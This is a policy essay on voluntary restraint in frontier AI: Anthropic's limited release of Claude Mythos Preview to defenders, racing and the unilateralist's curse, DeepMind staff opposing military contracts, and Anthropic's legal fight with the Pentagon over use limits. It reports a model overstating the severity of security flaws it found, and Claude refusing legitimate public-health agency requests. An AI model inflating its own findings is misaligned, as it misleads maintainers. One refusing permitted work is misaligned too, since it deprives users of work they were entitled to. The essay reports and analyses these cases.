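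Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It intended to release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

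Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the restriction justified in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). But a sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

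### How far ahead the model was

Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both. On an index that combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

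The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of extra searching. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype. If such a model were widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

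OpenAI responded within a week by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to users who passed its highest level of checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be good enough for stronger general models, and planned stricter controls only for the more permissive cyber versions.

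Unlike Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was generally available by 30 April, as Willison pointed out. AISI found the two models' hacking abilities comparable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences. A week later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a limited preview of a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

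Anthropic's lead was larger than these comparisons suggested. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, while others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. So within about three weeks, a rival had released a model with only part of this ability.

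### What nine weeks bought

Anthropic released a model of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Companies with their own security staff could use the head start to fix flaws.

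Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, benefited less. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, but only 75 had been fixed. Across all severities, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to the dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. Part of the gap between reports and fixes was due to timing, since maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public.

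However, the gap persisted almost five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger then listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings and marked 202 as fixed. The company's dashboard gave 421 fixes. Garrity, who works for a security vendor, also found that the model overstated the flaws' severity. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high.

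Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales and paid for much of the searching, while volunteers did much of the repair work. Anthropic chose which organisations could join the project, and the rest had to wait. On 2 June, it invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but these were unlikely to include a small hospital or town council. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for the work.

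On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions in some fields, to trusted partners. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to a weaker model, according to mythos.one, an unofficial site about the models. (A US government order took both models offline later that month.)

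Anthropic may well have solved the problem in those 18 days, or been close to solving it in May. But it stood to profit from the release and also judged whether the safeguards worked. A veto would have mattered more in June than in April, when an outside veto holder would probably have agreed with Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. In June, the veto holder could have demanded the test results for the new safeguards before allowing the release.

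### Adverse selection and racing

Voluntary restraint can fail even if the developer practising it does everything right. Adverse selection, racing and the unilateralist's curse can each cause this, and they require different remedies.

Voluntary withholding can leave the work to less careful developers, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose ten laboratories could sell a hacking model and five of them would screen their customers. If those five decide not to sell, the other five take over the market, and the share of customers who are screened falls from half to zero. Neither GPT-2 nor Mythos Preview is a clear example, because the work did not obviously pass to reckless people. The Brown team explained its reasons for publishing, and OpenAI screened users of its most permissive cyber models.

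Companies may race to release even when they are equally scrupulous. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of safety testing. If both wait, each earns $50 million. If only one releases early, it takes most of the market and earns $80 million, while the other earns $10 million. If both release early, they share the market again. A company that releases early also pays $10 million for the misuse that follows. The table shows what one company earns after that cost, in millions of dollars.

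| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50 | 10 |
| Company releases early | 70 | 40 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release early and earn $40 million each. If both had waited, each would have earned $50 million. A binding rule on both companies would solve the problem, but a rule on only one would leave that company with $10 million.

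Whether a company waits depends on how much misuse would cost it. If early release cost it $35 million, it would prefer to wait as long as it expected its rival to wait ($50 million against $45 million), so a credible promise between them would be enough to make both wait. If the cost were more than $40 million, it would wait whatever its rival did. Making developers pay for the harm they cause could therefore achieve some of what a veto would, at least for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for.

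OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement. The timing alone does not show that competition caused the release, though it looks like racing. OpenAI had said publicly that it expected its safeguards to be adequate for stronger models, and it may instead have judged the risk differently from Anthropic.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest differences of judgement can be enough to cause a harmful release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give an example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

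In their model, every actor wants to do what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of a release, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the release is in fact harmful, each actor has some probability p of wrongly judging it safe. With N actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten actors each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly releasing harmful research, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 20 actors, it rises to 88%.

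An actor can correct for this without talking to anyone. If all the others have considered the same release and held back, their restraint is evidence that the actor who favors it is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each actor should be under particular assumptions. If there are four actors and their errors vary as much as the projects' true values, each should go ahead only if its estimate of a project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

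The unilateralist's curse applies only to releases that do more harm than good. More than five groups could have published a full GPT-2 and one did, as the model predicts, but there is little evidence that publication did harm. When a release is beneficial, it helps to have many actors who can make it, because one overcautious laboratory cannot prevent it.

A veto can create the opposite problem. Suppose ten people can each block a release alone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be harmful. Together they will block 65% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. The problem also arises when several institutions review the same work. If a university committee, a company board and a regulator could each stop a release, and each wrongly blocked 10% of good releases,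 together they would block 27%.

A majority vote avoids both problems if the voters' errors are independent. The figures below are for ten people who are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful release goes ahead | Good release is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can release | 65% | Almost never |
| Any one person can veto | Almost never | 65% |
| Release needs six votes | 0.015% | 0.16% |

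Sahoo and colleagues propose a committee that needs five of its eight votes for a veto. On these assumptions, it would also do well, blocking about 0.04% of good transfers and, because a tied vote lets the transfer proceed, allowing about 0.5% of harmful ones.

Real voters rarely make independent errors, though, because they often read the same test results, come from the same field and work for the same employer. In the comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, for example, people who relied on tests of the early version would all have underestimated the model, and a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

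Even a small shared error makes a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose a misleading test fools all ten voters at once 5% of the time, and their other errors are independent and just common enough to keep each voter's total error rate at 10%. A majority would then approve a harmful release about 5% of the time, more than 300 times as often as before. Letting some members run their own tests would help, as would choosing members who do not all depend on the developer for information or income. Adding voters would not, because the same test would mislead them too.

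Who gets to vote also matters. A vote among the laboratories capable of a release would favour the optimists, because those that thought the work too dangerous may never have developed the ability to do it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the release would affect, which for a general-purpose model means nearly everyone.

The main objection to curbing unilateral action is that it has often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better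 than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

Both replies are reasonable, but neither solves the problem for a veto over AI research. An employee who publishes evidence that a company's model is dangerous is also acting alone and against the wishes of colleagues. A veto that covered this disclosure as well as the model's weights could hide the danger it was meant to contain.

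## Google DeepMind staff and the right to refuse military work

OpenAI and Anthropic held models back because their executives chose to. Employees at Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, have tried to stop their employer from selling AI to armed forces. They have petitioned, resigned and applied for union recognition, but as of early December 2026 they had no power to block a contract.

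### Promises that staff could not enforce

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Google has since let the US military use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons, which is roughly what co-founder Hassabis had ruled out as a condition of the sale. Google also promised DeepMind an ethics board but did not publish the members' names, so outsiders could not check whether the board ever looked at a military contract. After the sale the founders worked for Google, so enforcing the condition would have meant fighting their own employer.

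Staff had more success in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) attributes the success largely to Google's finances, since the company relied on advertising revenue and could easily give up a few million dollars. Maven continued without Google, and US forces have reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

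Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. In late April 2026, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, as Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. At least 580 of them, including 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed before Google agreed to the deal. Over 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate letter against the use of their work in weapons.

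The contract discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but The Next Web describes these clauses as advisory and reports that the government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings. The Pentagon runs the models on networks with no outside connection ("air-gapped" networks), so Google cannot see what users ask them to do. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage". If he is right, the last practical chance to stop a harmful use was before the company signed.

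Google's managers could still choose to turn down military work. At about the time they signed the Pentagon agreement, they withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm competition after an internal ethics review. Employees called the two decisions incoherent, but both are consistent with a review process that managers can follow or ignore.

### The union campaign

In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. The workers behind the bid wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 pledge. They also wanted an independent ethics oversight body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

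CWU members at DeepMind in the UK voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. The Next Web reported this as a vote by DeepMind's UK workers to unionise, but only CWU members took part, as Nolan explains. People who have already joined a union tend to favour one, so the figure is a poor guide to what other staff think.

Google refused to recognise the unions on 19 May. A spokesperson told AFP that the company had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but would meet the unions through ACAS, a public conciliation service (*Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). The parties then had 20 working days for talks, which they could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent state body whose process can force an employer to recognise a union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition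 but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

The unions applied to the committee on 12 November, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026). John Chadfield of the CWU complained that Google had left the talks to its personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith throughout. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) covers an earlier case that the same two unions brought against Google UK.

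A ballot is likely but not yet certain. The unions have asked the committee to confirm that they have enough support to hold one, and in November the organisers told colleagues to expect it in the coming months. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that staff would vote "soon", but gave no date.

The size of the electorate is also unclear. WIRED's figure was about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn's was 1,200 employees in London. The committee may have to decide who belongs to the group before anyone votes. It took up the same question this autumn for the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, who organise through the same CWU branch, after the two sides failed to agree about managers. The hearing was on 29 October, with a decision due by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*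 (2026). If the DeepMind group left out pure researchers, it would exclude some of the people Google would find hardest to replace.

If more people vote yes than no, Google will have to negotiate with the unions, but perhaps not about weapons. DeepMind's managers argue that bargaining would cover only holiday pay and hours. The Next Web also thinks that British collective bargaining does not extend to corporate strategy or government contracts. The unions' undated *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for recognition on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Google could therefore recognise the unions and bargain with them without giving up its Pentagon contracts. An individual right to refuse certain work has better prospects than an end to the contracts, because it looks more like a working condition.

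### Refusing, being consulted and stopping a project

The campaign's demands involve three different powers. The first is a right to refuse, which lets an employee stay out of a project without losing the job. British doctors who object to abortion have a similar right not to take part, but the patient can still have the procedure. The second is a right to be consulted, which obliges the employer to hear objections before going ahead, and perhaps to answer them. Only the third, a right to stop the project, is a veto, and an independent ethics body might or might not have that power.

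Refusal rarely stops a project, because the employer can usually find someone else. Suppose a military project needs ten engineers and the company employs 200 who could do the work. The company would run short only if at least 191 of them refused. But if only 12 people had the necessary skills, three refusals would leave it short, at least until it hired or trained a replacement.

A right to refuse military projects could still leave DeepMind staff contributing to military use, because the Pentagon agreement involves Gemini, a general-purpose model. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading long documents for office workers also makes it better at reading intelligence reports. Few people at DeepMind may ever work on anything labelled as military.

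DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", which would avoid this problem. Participants would abstain from work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, whoever the customer was. This would put pressure on Google's whole AI business, and the company could not respond by moving a few objectors to another team. A strike would not disable the models already on the Pentagon's networks, although they would fall behind newer ones.

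Some evidence suggests that Google badly needs these people. The staff who spoke to Steinhorn said that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years because it worries so much about losing researchers. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some company sources blamed partly on low morale (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). Insiders quoted in Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) listed a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts" among the laboratory's troubles, along with delayed models and prominent departures.

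This does not show that the Pentagon deal delayed Gemini. The sources are anonymous, and the laboratory had many other problems. Several top researchers left for competing AI companies, most of which also sell to the Pentagon, so they may have left for better prospects rather than because they objected to military work.

Staff also have less leverage than in 2018. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position. The Next Web values the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars, so a protest would have to cost Google far more than the Maven petition did to make dropping the work the cheaper choice. Some organisers also want to unionise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable. Researchers' power to strike may be greatest now, while their skills are scarce, but a legal right to refuse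 would remain even if they became easier to replace.

### Turner and Liguori

Turner's campaign inside Google began in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people. Google sold cloud services to parts of the department, and *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how an attempt to end those sales grew into an effort to prevent an unrestricted military contract. Turner sent a proposal to Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), nobody acted on it before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. Turner had reached the chief executive, as most employees never do, but nobody was obliged to reply before the decision.

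Turner resigned over the Pentagon deal, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several other employees publicly gave the same reason for leaving. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left in August to found a start-up, but there is no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through the grid. She came to object to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to Israel. She used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

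Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred staff from disparaging DeepMind for life. Google then said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), and Steinhorn reports that it is also looking at amending existing contracts. British law protects some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say, but an engineer who objects to a lawful military contract on moral grounds may not qualify. Changing the clause would therefore make it safer for staff to warn the public about military work, though Google has made no similar concession on the work itself.

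Resignations also weaken the campaign. Liguori had been active in the union drive, but she can't vote in the ballot now that she has left. If the strongest objectors keep resigning, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with military contracts, and the next protest will be smaller. A right to refuse would reduce this adverse selection within the company by letting objectors stay.

### A review body that can be overruled

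Turner has also published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, the rules he wanted Google to adopt. The first of its two red lines would bar Google's AI from any system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises independent judgement over each attack. The second would bar using it to turn bulk data into profiles of people whom investigators have no specific reason to suspect. The rules would still allow missile defence, logistics and translation.

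A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against the red lines. At least four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that handle public-sector work. The body would have ten working days to examine a sensitive contract and could take ten more. If it missed the deadline, the contract could go ahead. If it found a breach, the company could not proceed until the chief scientist or chief executive either began correcting the problem or explained in writing why the contract should go ahead anyway.

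The body could thus delay a contract but not block it. Turner relies on embarrassment instead. Every year, all the company's AI staff would learn how many times its leaders had overridden a finding. Employees could also ask whether leaders had overridden a finding against the deployment they were working on and, if so, leave that work without penalty. Many objectors could then cite a formal finding and withdraw at once, which might stop a project that depended on scarce skills even though nobody had a veto.

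The body would have one binding power. Nobody could remove the systems for monitoring and suspending a sensitive deployment without its approval.

Employees cannot object to classified uses they never hear about. If a government insisted on a right to "all lawful use", the company would demand to see the legal opinions behind the intended uses, and a neutral third party would verify compliance. But both sides would have to agree on the verifier, so a government that did not want one could reject every candidate. The company would then have to refuse the work or abandon its own rule.

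The April agreement would have failed the framework's test because it involved general-purpose Gemini models on a classified network. The framework allows air-gapped networks only for tasks away from the red lines, and only with narrow models whose licences expire after 12 months. Google's leaders could still have signed, but they would have had to explain the decision in writing, and the annual count would have included one or more overrides. Staff would not have seen the explanation, since a company lawyer would attend the body's meetings partly to keep those meetings legally privileged.

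Turner designed the framework so that people who disliked it could still accept it, and included provisions to bargain away, such as the body's right to appeal to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google signed without adopting even this advisory version, so it would probably have rejected a binding veto too.

### Should staff have a veto?

The democratic objection to a staff veto is that it would let DeepMind's unelected engineers block defence decisions that voters elect governments to make. If about 1,000 people in London could decide which AI the US military may use, they would have a power over American defence that most American voters lack. Google has defended its contracts as support for national security and has said it remains committed to human oversight of autonomous weapons.

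But a company that declines a contract doesn't overrule the government, which can still buy elsewhere or build its own system. Elected legislators have also decided less than the objection implies, because "any lawful purpose" leaves officials and their lawyers many choices that the law doesn't address. Turner's framework deals with this by letting the company drop its red lines once Congress passes substantial legislation on the same uses.

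This reply works only while the government has other suppliers. Organisers at DeepMind hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign in Britain. If employees at every leading laboratory won a veto and used it together, an elected government might be unable to buy a capability that its voters wanted. So a staff veto is easiest to reconcile with democracy when it barely limits what the military can do.

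The staff who object also don't represent the public, or even their colleagues. The 600 people who signed the letter were fewer than 1% of Google's employees, and Google says it has heard from DeepMind staff who oppose the union as well as from those who want it. Some engineers may be proud to work on defence. Executives don't represent the public any better, but they answer to the company's owners. How much this matters depends on the power staff are asking for. They need no mandate to refuse to build a targeting system themselves, because that decision concerns only their own labour, but stopping willing colleagues from building it requires a better justification, such as a ballot of everyone affected or a breach of a rule the company has already adopted.

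Nolan lists Google's rivals OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies with similar Pentagon agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. A successful veto at Google might have lost the company its government business without depriving the military of anything important. Maven's later history also suggests this.

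Supporters can answer that a careful supplier is useful only if it obtains strict terms. The Next Web reports that Google's agreement is more permissive than OpenAI's, which leaves OpenAI with full discretion over its safety mechanisms. On that evidence, Google's participation did not make military AI safer than a rival's would have. A refusal can also raise the price of the work or delay it, even if another supplier eventually takes it on. The amount of harm this would prevent is uncertain, and probably small with at least five other willing suppliers.

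Armed forces also worry that a supplier's staff could withdraw a model in the middle of a war, after the military has built its planning around it. This is a good argument against letting employees halt a system already in use, but it has little force against a vote before the company signs or renews a contract, when the military still has time to find another supplier.

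## Anthropic's contract limits on military use

Anthropic ruled out some military uses of its AI, as DeepMind's staff wanted Google to do. In February 2026 the US government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and defence contractor. The dispute was about using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

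This kind of use limit is a voluntary restraint written into a contract. It binds the customer, but the supplier can drop it at any time, and nobody outside the contract can enforce it.

### What the limits covered

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but it always barred the two disputed uses.

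The limits caused little trouble for about two years. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Finding a breach and doing something about it

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, ran on systems that Anthropic could not observe. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything. The company also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

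Suppose an analyst used Claude to build profiles of thousands of Americans from location data bought from brokers. Anthropic would find out only if an official, a contractor or a journalist revealed it. Even asking questions proved risky for the company. One of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who handled the negotiations, still listed the episode among his reasons for calling the company a threat.

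Proof of a breach would not have helped much either. Anthropic could have refused to renew the contract or withheld its next model, but the existing model would have kept running. It could have sued, but the evidence would probably have been classified, and a court would have struggled to value the company's own loss from the surveillance of people who were not parties to the contract. Anthropic also supplied Claude through other companies' platforms, so its first claim might have been against one of them rather than the Pentagon.

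Training a model to refuse certain requests avoids the problem of detection, but it can stop legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A customer that tests a model before deployment, as the Pentagon does, can find such refusals and reject the model.

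### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

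Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the military couldn't do without Claude, although the first implied that Claude endangered national security.

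Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as payroll.

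Michael wrote the four-page risk assessment afterwards, on 2 March, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But a government, unlike an ordinary customer, can also punish a supplier by driving away its other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the consequences. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and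 Drug Administration, which has no military role.

### Two courts, opposite answers

Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. A federal district court in California heard the challenges to the wider orders and to the designation under a military procurement law. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

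On 26 March, the California court suspended the measures challenged there. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Its judges were reluctant to manage wartime military procurement for the sake of one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

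The final rulings also conflicted. On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system |
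| Whether Anthropic posed it | No, because the law concerns hidden attacks, not open disagreement about terms | Yes, because limits on Claude left the Pentagon unsure it would work as needed |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

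The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws and partly from how the judges read the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority gave weight to the times Claude had refused government requests and to the dispute over a military operation. Judge Lin noted that the health agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation.

On free speech, the majority pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept buying from the company until it refused the clause (Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). Judge Lin replied, in effect, that the limits were just as old, and that officials began talking about a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the clause and criticized the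 government publicly, so its timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the government.

The technical case for the designation was weak. Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped relying on this claim and instead argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage, though the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

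The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse wrote on 20 November that this record made a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was also expected to appeal against the California ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*,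 2026).

In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. It covers only the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. The government has conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic. Yet Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping the company's products entirely. A cautious contractor may therefore give up far more than the law requires.

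### Who should decide

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Amy Zegart makes a similar case in a collection of essays by Stanford researchers (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues (2026), *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?*). She compares Anthropic to a company that makes one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft is used in war.

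Zegart also calls the talk of mass surveillance misleading, because the Pentagon's intelligence agencies focus abroad and already work under legal limits. A strict rule that a human must make every decision could be dangerous, for instance if the military needed an autonomous system to intercept a nuclear missile.

The Pentagon's other argument was about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions to their limits, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission in real time. An officer under attack may not have time to call.

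Anthropic replied partly on technical grounds. Amodei told the Pentagon that training and testing had shown Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Curt Langlotz, another Stanford author, gives the example that human analysts could once examine only a tiny fraction of the intelligence the government gathered, but AI can do the work of thousands of them. The government may also be free to analyse personal data it buys from companies, even where it could not collect the same data itself.

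Anthropic also denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) object to the standard itself, because national law may fall short of international human rights law and a government may show that it doesn't intend to follow its own laws. They add that a company that accepts the standard in the United States will find it harder to resist a government elsewhere whose laws allow worse abuses. They also note that draft rules for civilian agencies would require AI suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

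Other supporters objected mainly to the punishment. Langlotz agrees that companies should not set military strategy, but thinks a government should not threaten a company's existence because it dislikes the company's values. Industry groups argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and harmed the wider technology sector.

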